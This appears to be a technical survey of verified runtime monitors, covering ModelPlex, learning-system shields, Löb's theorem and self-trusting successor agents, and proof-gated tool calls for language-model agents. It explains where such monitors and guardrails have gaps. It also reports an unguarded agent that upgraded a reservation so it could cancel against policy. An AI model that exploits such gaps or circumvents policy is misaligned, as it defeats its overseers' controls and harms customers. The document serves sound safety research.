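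Call this cycle α, and write α* for any number of repetitions. *Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for systems that mix computing steps with continuous motion. In it, [α]P means that P is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. The safety claim has the form

A → [α*]S,

or "from every state satisfying A, every run of the model stays safe". For the tank, A and S are both 0 ≤ x ≤ 10.

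The proof shows that one cycle can't break this condition. After t seconds the level is x + ft. Since t is at most 2 and f is at most (10 − x)/2, the level is at most x + (10 − x) = 10. The condition is therefore an invariant of the model.

This proof allows for the window because the limit on f leaves room for 2 seconds of filling, so the conclusion still holds as the level changes after the reading. If the controller ran only every 4 seconds, the limit would fall to (10 − x)/4. The proof also covers any controller that stays within the limits, including one that fills the tank at half the permitted rate.

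### From the model to a test on two readings

Suppose the sensors record the state at one moment and again a little later. The proof covers what happened in between if some run of the model leads from the first reading to the second. With a plus sign marking the later values, that condition is

⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ and f = f⁺ and t = t⁺).

Testing it directly would mean searching through runs and solving differential equations while the tank fills. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the condition in advance:

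1. It replaces "any number of cycles" with one cycle. If one cycle explains the readings, α* does too.
2. It turns the free choice of flow into "there is an f such that…".
3. It solves the differential equation, which gives the level x + fT after time T.
4. It substitutes the recorded values f⁺ and t⁺ for f and T, which removes the "there is".

The prover can't prove what is left, because it is true for some readings and false for others. It is plain arithmetic, though, and it is the monitor:

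−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (10 − x)/2, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ 2.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes the monitor as finishing the proof at run time for two concrete states. This takes far less work than the original proof, because evaluating a formula for particular numbers takes time proportional to its length, while deciding whether it holds for all numbers can take doubly exponential time. To allow for rounding errors, the monitor computes with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact values. Rounding may therefore cause a false alarm, but it can't make the monitor accept a bad reading.

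Mitsch and Platzer warn that these conditions are easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, one might write t⁺ = 0 because the controller sets t to 0, but the stopwatch has been running again by the second reading. For quantities the model never changes, such as the sampling interval, the monitor can also check the frame assumption by testing that they have stayed the same.

### Readings that pass and readings that fail

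Suppose the tank holds 9 liters. The limit on the flow is then (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 liters per second.

The *controller monitor* runs after the controller has chosen a flow and before the command reaches the valves. It accepts a flow of 0.4 but rejects 0.8, because the tank would exceed 10 liters after 1.25 seconds, possibly before the next reading. The monitor replaces the rejected command with a *fallback action*, which here is to drain the tank at 1 liter per second.

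The monitor has to test the command while the level is still safe. Monitoring only the safety limit would be simpler, but "at most 10 liters" is true at 9 liters whatever flow the controller has chosen. If the next reading came 2 seconds later, the tank would hold 10.6 liters and would have been over the limit for 0.75 seconds. Monitoring the invariant is no better, since for this tank it is the same condition.

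The *model monitor* compares two successive readings at the start of each cycle. After 2 seconds at 0.4 liters per second, the level should be 9.8. A reading of 9.9 fails the check, even though the tank is below its limit and the controller acted correctly. An extra 0.05 liters per second is entering the tank from an unknown source, so the proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over.

That alarm might have come too late. If the controller had chosen 0.5, which the controller monitor permits, the same disturbance would have taken the level to 10.1 before the next reading. The *prediction monitor* accounts for this by assuming a bound on the disturbance. If the stray flow is at most 0.05 in either direction, the monitor requires 9 + 2(f + 0.05) ≤ 10, so f can be at most 0.45, and the monitor rejects 0.5 in advance while still accepting 0.4.

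A small gap between check and use remains within each cycle. In the model, reading the level, choosing a flow and moving the valve take no time. If the valve moves 0.1 seconds after the reading and an old inflow of 0.4 continues until then, the tank gains 0.04 liters that the limit of 0.5 doesn't allow for. The designer has to model that delay or include its effect in the disturbance bound.

### What the theorems require

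By the model monitor theorem, if A → [α*]S is proved, the first state satisfies A, and every successive pair of readings passes the monitor, then the latest state satisfies S. This holds because each passing pair is linked by part of a run of α*. These parts join into a single run from the first state to the latest, and the proof shows that every run of α* starting in a state that satisfies A is safe.

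This theorem is about the present state. The one for the prediction monitor looks ahead. If the invariant holds now and the chosen action passes, the invariant will hold in every state the system can reach before the next cycle, under any disturbance within the bound. Four conditions matter in practice:

- **Sampling interval.** The controller and monitors must run at least as often as the model assumes. The test t⁺ ≤ 2 detects a late cycle, but only once it is late.
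- **Bounded disturbance.** If the real flow could differ from the model by any amount, water could surge in and out between two readings without leaving a trace in either.
- **Sensor error.** The simple tank model assumes an exact gauge. If the gauge can be wrong by up to u, the controller has to treat the level as u higher than the reading when it sets the inflow.
- **A proved fallback.** Somebody must also prove that the fallback is safe from the states in which it may have to start.

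The last condition is easier to meet for a bad command than for a departure from the model. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a suitable fallback can always repair a bad command, because the command has not yet had any physical effect. Their weaker theorem about departures from the model shows that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had stepped in when the departure began. But the monitor can detect a departure only from its effects, so without a prediction monitor the fallback may start from a state that is already unsafe.

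Switching to a trusted controller was an established idea. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, a 1990s design that switches controllers this way. Unlike Simplex, ModelPlex uses a prover to derive its monitors from the verified model and prove them correct, and it tests the physical part of the model as well as the control decisions.

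### How well the method performed

Mitsch and Platzer derived controller monitors for several systems that earlier researchers had proved safe. Their newer prover, KeYmaera X, fully automated the process. A monitor's size here is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators it contains.

| System | Size | Time to derive (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.3 |
| Cruise control | 78 | 3.3 |
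| Speed-limit control | 163 | 2.1 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 23.4 |

Their older prover had produced a speed-limit monitor with 2,452 operators. It also relied on unverified software to simplify the results, so they had to prove each monitor correct again, which took more than 1,000 seconds each for the cruise control and the robot. But KeYmaera X could not yet produce prediction monitors. The only one they report, for the water tank, took 31 manual steps in the older prover.

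They tested the monitors in a simulation of the tank, with a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow. Between 12 and 14 seconds a small extra flow disturbed the tank, and the model monitor caught it at 14 seconds, in time for the fallback to keep the level safe. The controller monitor alone would have missed it. In the 2018 paper, Mitsch and Platzer averaged results over 100 runs of 50 cycles for each system they simulated. The monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were exact, but misclassified some when the sensors had random errors.

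These results are good evidence that a prover can generate compact monitors quickly, but much weaker evidence about physical machines, because the disturbances in both papers were simulated and chosen by the researchers.

The 2016 paper also left the translation from formula to machine code for later. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a system that performs this translation. VeriPhy uses KeYmaera X to prove the model safe and a second prover, Isabelle/HOL, for the proofs about interval arithmetic.

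### Departures that the sensors don't show

A monitor can detect only departures that show up in its measurements. Suppose the tank's gauge always reads 1 liter low. The tank holds 9 liters, the gauge shows 8, and the controller chooses the maximum inflow of (10 − 8)/2 = 1 liter per second. Two seconds later the tank holds 11 liters and the gauge shows 10. The model predicted 8 + 2 × 1 = 10, so both the controller monitor and the model monitor pass.

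Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper addresses this objection by assuming that a reading can be wrong by at most a known amount, Δ. The controller must choose an action that is safe for every true level the reading could represent. The monitor then checks whether some true level within Δ of the first reading could have led to one within Δ of the second. If Δ is 1 liter, a reading of 8 could mean a true level of 9, so the inflow limit is (10 − 8 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the tank with the faulty gauge stops at exactly 10 liters. The drawback is that a tank with an accurate gauge never fills beyond 9.

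Comparing only neighboring readings still misses slow drift. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's constant speed with an error of up to Δ = 0.1, so two correct readings can differ by up to 0.2. Suppose the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Each neighboring pair passes, but no constant speed fits all four because the first and last differ by 0.3.

To catch this, the improved monitor tracks the range of true values that fit all the readings so far. After the first reading, the speed must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The second narrows the range to 0.5–0.6, and the third leaves only 0.6. The fourth requires at least 0.7, so no speed fits all four readings and the monitor raises an alarm. It needs to store only the current range, not the earlier readings.

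This answers the objection for errors within a known bound. If the gauge is off by 2 liters and the designer has set Δ to 1, the theorem doesn't apply, and a constant offset would still pass the test. Mitsch and Platzer suggest comparing several sensors to detect faulty ones, which helps if the sensors don't all fail in the same way. Comparing sensors doesn't help with anything the model leaves out. For example, if the model has variables for the car ahead but none for a pedestrian, the monitor can't test for a pedestrian.

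### Monitors around learning systems

A controller monitor tests only the chosen action, so it works equally well when nobody understands the controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer used such a monitor to constrain reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. While the model monitor passes, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. They proved that the learner then stays safe during and after training. In their preliminary experiments with a simple cruise control, the constrained learner also found safe behavior sooner than the unconstrained one.

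When the model monitor fails, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the learner try any action. They reason that the model's list of safe actions is no longer justified, but the other actions aren't justified either. In the tank, an unexplained 0.1 liters would free the learner to choose full inflow, even though draining would still be the sensible response. Fulton and Platzer partly addressed this by rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes, which reduced the number of unsafe states in their experiments. Letting the learner try any action would be acceptable in a simulator but hard to defend in a car.

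A better response to an uncertain model is to measure what is uncertain. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allowed for a finite set of candidate models. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), by Feng, Zhu and colleagues, instead allows for unknown quantities and proves safety for every value within given bounds. For example, a train moving at speed v with guaranteed braking b needs v²/(2b) meters to stop. At 20 m/s, that is 400 meters if b is only 0.5 m/s². If measurements during the journey raise b to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance falls to 250 meters, and the monitor can let the train accelerate in places where it would previously have had to brake.

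Since measurements are noisy, each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit on the total risk, and each update uses up part of it. If the limit is one in a million, the train stays safe with a probability of at least 0.999999. The part of the program that selects which measurements to combine has no access to their values, because otherwise it could select the ones that happened to give a favorable answer.

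Feng and colleagues also handle measurements that go out of date. The slope of the track affects braking, but a slope measurement applies only where the train was at the time. If the slope's effect can change by at most k per meter, the monitor makes its estimate more pessimistic at the rate kv, where v is the train's speed, so the premise stays true during the window but becomes less precise. With k = 0.001 m/s² per meter and a speed of 20 meters per second, the monitor allows for another 0.02 m/s² every second until a new measurement arrives.

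The same protection doesn't cover quantities that the designer treats as constant. The monitor can only tighten its bounds on those. If the designer treats the train's response to the brakes as constant, the monitor keeps using a figure measured on dry rails after it starts to rain, and the guarantee no longer applies.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied monitor conditions to neural networks that drive a car along a highway. The system can replace an unsafe choice with a fallback or with the network's highest-ranked action that meets the conditions. They also tried to prove in advance that a network's choice would meet the conditions in every state the invariant permits. A successful proof makes the controller monitor unnecessary, but the physical model still needs testing on the road.

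For two networks trained in a supplied simulator, the attempt instead revealed many unsafe choices, partly because the simulator didn't match the written specification on which the safety proof was based. The proof's assumptions were therefore already false during the networks' training.

Other recent work does some of the proving at run time. A neural network can learn a *certificate*, a function that serves as a proof that a controller is safe, but someone must then verify the certificate. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies it only for the regions that the system actually enters, and reports little overhead in a satellite rendezvous. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cover monitoring for systems that behave partly at random. Verifying a region during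 the run avoids a proof about every possible state, but the prover's running time again becomes part of the window between check and use, so the result is useful only if it arrives before the system leaves the region.

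## Löb's theorem and agents that promise to prove their actions later

A machine that verifies its certificates during the run begins acting before all of its proofs exist, so whoever starts it has to trust proofs that haven't been written yet. This is a particular problem for an agent that must justify every action by proof, because in general it can't prove that its own future proofs will be correct.

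Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves its goal. They wanted such an agent to be able to build a successor of the same kind, which could build another, like identical tiles covering a floor. An agent that keeps running is in the same position toward its later self as toward a successor it builds.

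### What the first agent has to prove

Suppose the payment agent shuts down on Friday and a successor takes over on Monday. Before shutting down, the Friday agent must decide whether to give the successor access to the account. The successor will make a payment only after proving that the payment is safe, and if the successor makes no payments, the account stays in credit. Giving the successor access is therefore safe if every payment it makes is safe.

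Let T be the system of axioms and rules that both agents use, and write □φ for "T proves φ". By reading the successor's program, the Friday agent can establish, for any payment b:

If the successor makes payment b, then □safe(b).

But it needs to establish this:

If the successor makes payment b, then safe(b).

The missing step is □safe(b) → safe(b), and the first agent needs it for every b because it can't predict which payments the successor will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff insisted on this uncertainty, which they called the Vingean principle. If the first agent could work out every choice in advance, it would have little need for a successor. The statement □φ → φ, for every φ, is the *soundness scheme* of T.

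The difficulty with this step is that the Friday agent hasn't seen the successor's proofs. If the successor sent over a finished proof, the Friday agent could check it line by line and accept the conclusion, since both use the same axioms. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may act once it has verified a sentence A₀. The machine might have a short proof that a proof of A₀ exists, while the proof of A₀ itself is astronomically long. It can then prove that A₀ is provable, but can't conclude from this that A₀ is true.

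### Löb's theorem

Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The theorem holds for any T that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

Arithmetic can encode statements about proofs, including statements that refer to themselves. For any φ, one can therefore construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". The proof also uses three facts about provability. If T proves something, T also proves that it is provable. If an implication and its condition are both provable, so is its conclusion, and T can prove this. T can also prove □φ → □□φ. The argument then runs inside T:

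1. L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because line 1 is provable.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), because provability carries across the inner implication too.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, which is the assumption.
7. □L → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. L, because line 7 is what L states.
9. □L, because T has now proved L.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

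Löb's theorem holds for every sentence φ. If the Friday agent could prove □safe(b) → safe(b) for every payment b, T would prove that every payment is safe, including one that overdraws the account. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when φ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a system of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. A consistent T can prove □safe(b) → safe(b) only for payments it can already prove safe, a limit known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

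The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the three conditions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacement logics that avoid this.

Limiting the length of the successor's proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a bounded form of the theorem, after Critch (2019). Roughly, if a system can verify for all large k that a claim is true whenever it has a proof of at most k steps, then for large enough k the system has such a proof. For one fixed limit, the Friday agent could check every possible proof up to that length, but it would then have done the successor's work in advance.

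The same theorem is useful when proving a statement makes it true. Proving that a payment is safe doesn't make it safe, but a proof can have this effect when programs act on what they prove. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If φ is the statement that both programs cooperate, then □φ → φ holds because of how the programs work, so Löb's theorem gives a proof of φ and both cooperate.

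### Weaker successors and other repairs

The Friday agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the soundness scheme for T, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness scheme for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄. After five handovers the successor uses T, and it can't approve another agent like itself. Starting with a larger n only delays this. An agent could start with a system that contains every Tₙ, but it would have to pick a particular n for its successor, which leaves a finite number of further handovers.

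The weaker systems also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones. For any given height, Peano arithmetic can prove that the player eventually beats every hydra of that height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. A system that also assumes Peano arithmetic's proofs are right for every height can prove the general claim. Each handover therefore loses some reasoning ability, which usually defeats the purpose of building a successor.

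Loosening the rule for action can make an agent approve unsafe actions. Suppose the agent approves a payment b exactly when b is safe or T proves that this same test approves b, so that A(b) ↔ safe(b) ∨ □A(b). T proves □A(b) → A(b) from this definition, so by Löb's theorem T also proves A(b) for every payment, and the agent approves them all.

Weaver notes that changing the licensing rule, for instance to let the machine act on a proof that A₀ is provable, would handle the case of the astronomically long proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered allowing any number of such layers ("T proves that T proves that…"), but the first agent then knows only that T proves that some number of layers is enough. To conclude that such a number exists, it would need the soundness scheme again. Weaver's own solution adds to arithmetic a separate notion of *assertibility*, which follows weaker rules than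 truth does.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep trust from running out, both with odd side effects. In one, an infinite sequence of equally strong systems each trusts the next. Unrestricted trust would be inconsistent, so at stage n the system must first confirm that the number n doesn't encode a contradiction in standard set theory. T can confirm this for each particular number but can't prove it for all of them at once, which avoids the inconsistency. However, the first system also proves that some number does encode a contradiction, so an agent using it would believe that standard set theory is inconsistent.

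The other method adds a number κ whose value the system can't determine. If κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ, the agent may conclude φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves an action safe for κ more steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1. Someone outside the system can take κ to be as large as they like, so trust need not end at any particular handover. The meaning κ would have for the agent is unclear. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as technical demonstrations, not as designs for a real agent.

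### Trust as an expected value

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. That removes the obstacle but doesn't show that an agent will trust its successor. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch positive results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

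In *updateless decision theory*, an agent judges its possible responses by the beliefs it had before it observed anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If its results depend only on how it behaves, self-modification can't help, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behavior. But this agent makes every decision at the start, so it has no later decisions to trust.

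In the other version, the agent chooses each response when the occasion arises. Demski and colleagues prove that it won't strictly prefer to modify itself, given five assumptions. One is that each modification changes only one response and can't trigger further modifications. Another, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax, is harder to accept: the agent must value its future choice at least as highly as the best option it can now identify, even though it doesn't know which option it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

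For example, suppose the Friday agent considers how to respond if it sees a balance of 120 on Monday. The best response it can identify is worth 10, and it could write that response into its code now. If it expects its free choice on Monday to be worth only 9, because it might miscalculate, it gains 1 by fixing the response in advance. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that such a shortfall carries through the proof without growing, so a modification can look better by at most that amount. The agent may still prefer the modification unless learning reduces the shortfall to zero.

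In these results, the agent estimates that leaving its successor alone is best, rather than proving that the successor is right. This is a much weaker kind of trust, and it also requires the agent to have probabilities about its own calculations. Demski and colleagues present their proofs as preliminary and have only conjectures about a realistic method for finding those probabilities.

### Can the agent simply believe its logic?

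Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that the agent never needed the missing proof. The symbols of a logic refer to nothing until someone supplies a *semantics*, a mapping from formulas to things in the world. Soundness is a claim about that mapping, so the rules for manipulating symbols can't guarantee it. Rogers gives the example of a chess program that lacks the castling rule, which may reason correctly from the rules it has and still reach wrong conclusions about real games.

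On this view, an agent that acts on its own proofs already believes, without proof, that its logic fits the world, which Rogers calls a metalogical belief. This belief applies equally to a successor's valid proofs, so the agent has no special reason to distrust them. The belief is open to correction, and if the agent's conclusions don't match the world, the agent should revise its logic or its semantics.

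In the discussion that followed, Demski asked what an agent built this way would do differently. Suppose it reasons in a logic L and adds the axiom "L is sound". It now has a stronger logic L′, which lets it trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, such as itself. If it instead adds "L together with this axiom is sound", it becomes inconsistent. If it adds nothing, it is the same agent as before and still can't approve its successor. Rogers had first thought that any such axiom would cause a contradiction, and accepted the correction about L′, but replied that the agent's reasoning doesn't need to change and that its designers should just stop requiring it to prove that its semantics is sound.

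Demski's objection seems right about the original agent, which acts only on proofs. A belief held outside its logic can't fill a gap in a proof. If the designers drop the requirement for proof, they need to state the new rule for action. Rogers has a stronger case in arguing that it isn't irrational to rely on a logic without proving it sound, because the agent does this whenever it acts on a proof of its own. Demski later conceded that insisting on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle had been a mistake, but did not claim to have understood the proposal.

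### Measuring a premise later, or proving a new claim

An agent can postpone either a measurement or a proof, and Löb's theorem suggests that only postponing a proof requires trust in future proofs. This is an inference from the theorem, not a result in any of these papers.

Suppose the Friday agent proves that paying 100 is safe whenever the balance is at least 100, and programs its successor to pay only under that condition. The Friday agent can then prove that the handover is safe without using □. The successor only has to check the balance, so it doesn't need a theorem prover. Shakey's triangle tables and ModelPlex's monitors also contained conditions prepared in advance, which left only a test for later.

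Suppose that on Monday the landlord asks for payment through a new service with its own fees and rules. The successor then has to prove the safety of a plan that didn't exist on Friday. The Friday agent can know only that the successor will have a proof, and it needs the soundness scheme to infer from this that the plan will be safe.

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a successor from using a theorem stored over the weekend, even if the successor relies on a record that someone proved it. T has already proved this particular claim φ, so □φ → φ is trivially provable in T. The successor can recheck the stored proof if it doubts the record, though it still has to trust its memory, as any agent does.

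The number of later cases doesn't matter either, because one theorem can state that, for every amount n, a payment of n is safe whenever the balance is at least n. The successor can then make payments that the Friday agent never considered individually.

Some later proofs, however, are no more troublesome than measurements. If the successor only has to show that 120 − 100 is at least 0, T can prove that the method of calculation never gives a wrong answer, so the Friday agent can approve that method in advance, as it would a reliable gauge. Approval depends on whether T can prove the successor's method sound. T can do this for simple arithmetic on given numbers, but not for a general prover as strong as T itself.

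The obstacle also arises only when an agent must approve later proofs in advance. When Shakey needed a new plan, STRIPS constructed new proofs, and the robot acted once they were complete. Shakey did not have to prove beforehand that all its future plans would be sound. Likewise, if the payment agent has to justify only its next payment, it can prove that payment safe just before making it. Giving a successor access to the account is different, because Friday's action is safe only if Monday's proofs are right.

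### A checker with its own justification

A separate checker can free the agent from having to justify its logic. Suppose the bank makes a payment only after a small program, which neither agent can alter, has checked a proof in T that the payment is safe. The people who installed the checker have their own reasons for accepting T, such as an argument in a stronger system or mathematicians' long experience with it. The bank doesn't need T to prove its own soundness, because the checker examines only finished proofs. The successor can be far more capable than the checker, or even dishonest. Language-model agents can submit proofs to checkers in the same way.

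This is close to what Rogers wanted, and it answers Demski's question by specifying a different rule for action. The justification still rests on an unproved belief about T, but the people who installed the checker hold that belief, and the agent doesn't have to derive it.

The difficulty returns if the Friday agent must prove, using only T, that the checked successor will be safe. It also returns if the successor tries to replace the checker with one that accepts a stronger logic, since T can't show that the stronger logic is sound. A faster checker for the same logic is easier to approve because the old checker can verify a proof that the two accept exactly the same proofs. This equivalence doesn't depend on whether those proofs are right.

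A checker can also block good changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, by Rice's theorem, no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives related limits for agents that adopt a change only after verifying it. A proof checker doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject anything without a valid proof. But the successor may not find a proof in time, leaving the rent unpaid.

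### From a true statement to a safe payment

The formal agent also depends on assumptions about its environment. Rogers notes that the usual setup gives both agents perfect information and complete control, so a proof guarantees success. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) allows less ideal environments, but the agent must be able to prove certain basic properties of them. Demski and colleagues exclude race conditions between self-modifications by definition and assume that every modification works. They also leave out the hardware, provided it runs the software faithfully. These simplifications are sensible for studying whether an agent can trust itself, but they exclude the kind of failure that emptied DynamoDB's address record.

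Even if the successor could simply assume the soundness scheme, its proof would still cover only the situation at the time of check, not the later one in which it pays. To prove a claim about the later situation, it would need an axiom that nobody withdraws money in the meantime. Accepting the soundness scheme would then include accepting that axiom, but someone could still withdraw money.

Rogers also separates trust in a successor's reasoning from trust that it will act on that reasoning. In the formal model, the successor by definition carries out the action it has proved safe, but a real payment order passes through other programs, and someone can edit it on the way. If the bank checks the balance and pays in one atomic step, neither a withdrawal nor an edit can overdraw the account, even if the successor's logic is unsound.

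## Language-model agents that must supply proofs before acting

The bank's proof checker closely resembles some software for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking system or a payment service. Three designs from 2026 put a gate between the agent and its tools that lets a call through only if it passes a formal check. This guarantee holds even if the model behind the agent produces faulty or even malicious calls. The designs differ in how much they allow to change between the check and the call.

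Some related work uses "proof" more loosely. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses it to mean a record of approvals, assumptions and outcomes that an auditor can replay later. The record helps assign responsibility, but it doesn't derive an action's safety from premises.

### Soteria's airline rule

Soteria verifies an agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tool. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, illustrate it with an airline agent that may cancel a reservation only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The formal version of the rule is:

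For every call c that cancels reservation r, there is an earlier call c′ that checked r for flown flights and returned "none flown".

The language model writes its plan as a flowchart of tool calls, with conditions on the branches. Soteria translates the flowchart and the rules into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, and adds a log of the calls made along each path. Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets the tool's stated preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every path ends with a log that satisfies the rules. In the paper's example of a faulty plan, the agent looks up the reservation, finds that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because no path checks whether any flights have already been flown, and the model uses the error message to write a new plan.

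The corrected plan includes the check. Suppose the check returns "none flown" at 13:58, the flight leaves at 14:00, and the cancellation runs at 14:01. The rule holds because the log contains a passing check before the cancellation, but the airline has cancelled the reservation of a passenger who is in the air. Verification establishes only that the agent made the check and got the required answer, not that the answer is still true when the cancellation runs.

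Soteria also has a run-time monitor, but it doesn't close this gap. Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the log and evaluates the same formulas. A check from an hour ago therefore counts as much as one from a second ago, and a newer check that fails doesn't override an older one that passed. An agent that checks again at 14:01 and gets the answer "flown" could still cancel without breaking the formula, because the log still contains the passing check from 13:58. Checking again can't help unless the rule is written so that only the latest check counts.

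The formal model explains why nobody would notice this problem in testing. In the model, the environment changes only when a tool writes to it. This is the frame assumption again, and it is more accurate for a test database than for an airport, where conditions can change without any tool call.

"No flight has been flown" isn't a stable premise, because a plane can depart after the check. Requiring a recent check would shorten the time between check and cancellation, but the formulas would need a clock to express this, since they order calls by step number. The airline could close the gap by having the cancellation tool test the flight status and cancel in a single transaction. In the paper's example, the tool cancels any reservation it receives without enforcing the policy.

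### How well Soteria performed

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail service, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs such as editing documents and managing files. They compared it with an agent without any guardrail and with three other safeguards, using four language models. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. The results for the strongest model and one of the small ones were:

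| Model | Tasks | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Airline | 50.0% | 60.0% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Retail | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
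| GPT-5.4-mini | Toolathlon | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.05 | $0.03 |

Soteria costs more on the service tasks because it makes a new plan every time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which also helps the agent avoid some wasted steps.

These figures come from a single attempt at each task, with up to eight retries for each plan. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries. In those runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that has no plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. At least for a weaker model, much of Soteria's advantage seems to depend on allowing many retries.

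Soteria's agents broke no rules in any of the tests. This is expected, because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. A cancellation based on an outdated check would not have counted as a violation. The rules also reduced task completion on Toolathlon, where Opus without a guardrail completed 30.2% of the tasks, including those in which it broke rules.

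The guarantee depends on the formulas, the tool descriptions, Dafny and the monitor. A language model drafted the formulas and people corrected them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. One unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so the passenger would qualify for a cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but their two main cancellation formulas would accept it if the agent reread the reservation after the upgrade and checked for flown flights.

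### A proof with every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a separate proof for each tool call, and its model lets the world change while the agent prepares the proof. The agent works inside a sandbox. A program called the Airlock holds the credentials for the tools and runs a call only after checking a proof that the call respects an agreed contract. The proofs are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. In the running example, a travel agency's agent must book three nights for at most 2,000 euros in hotels rated 7 or higher, and may send the client's passport only to the consulate.

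Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in s, might pass through s′. This covers other people's actions during the call as well as the tool's own effects. A call is *admissible* in s if

there is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C.

Without the first condition, an agent could make a call that the model doesn't cover. Every modeled outcome of that call would be safe, but only because there would be no modeled outcomes.

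The agent sees only part of the state, its *view*, and needs time to find a proof. Meanwhile the Airlock repeats a *control step*, in which it reads the state and then waits or intervenes to protect the contract. Let Rₙ(s, s′) mean that at most n control steps can lead from s to s′. To make a call up to n steps after seeing view v, the agent has to prove its *obligation*:

For all states s and s′ in which the contract is active, if View(s) = v and both C(s) and Rₙ(s, s′) hold, then the call is admissible in s′.

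The payment agent described at the start proved something about s and then acted in s′. Here the proof must instead cover every s′ that the agent can't rule out. If more than n steps pass, or the agent makes another call in the meantime, the Airlock discards the request and the agent needs a new proof.

The obligation is much easier to meet when it rests on a premise that stays true. Suppose Q is true in every state that fits the view, Q implies that the call is admissible, and no control step can make Q false. Then Q holds after any number of steps, so the agent can choose any n. If Q can become false, but only gradually, the agent can prove the obligation for a limited n by leaving a margin.

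### The payment with other people withdrawing

Suppose the contract requires the balance to stay at or above 0, and the agent wants to pay 100. Other account holders can withdraw up to 10 during each control step and up to 10 while the payment runs. The bank refuses any of their withdrawals that would overdraw the account, so waiting never breaks the contract. But the bank would let the agent's payment overdraw the account.

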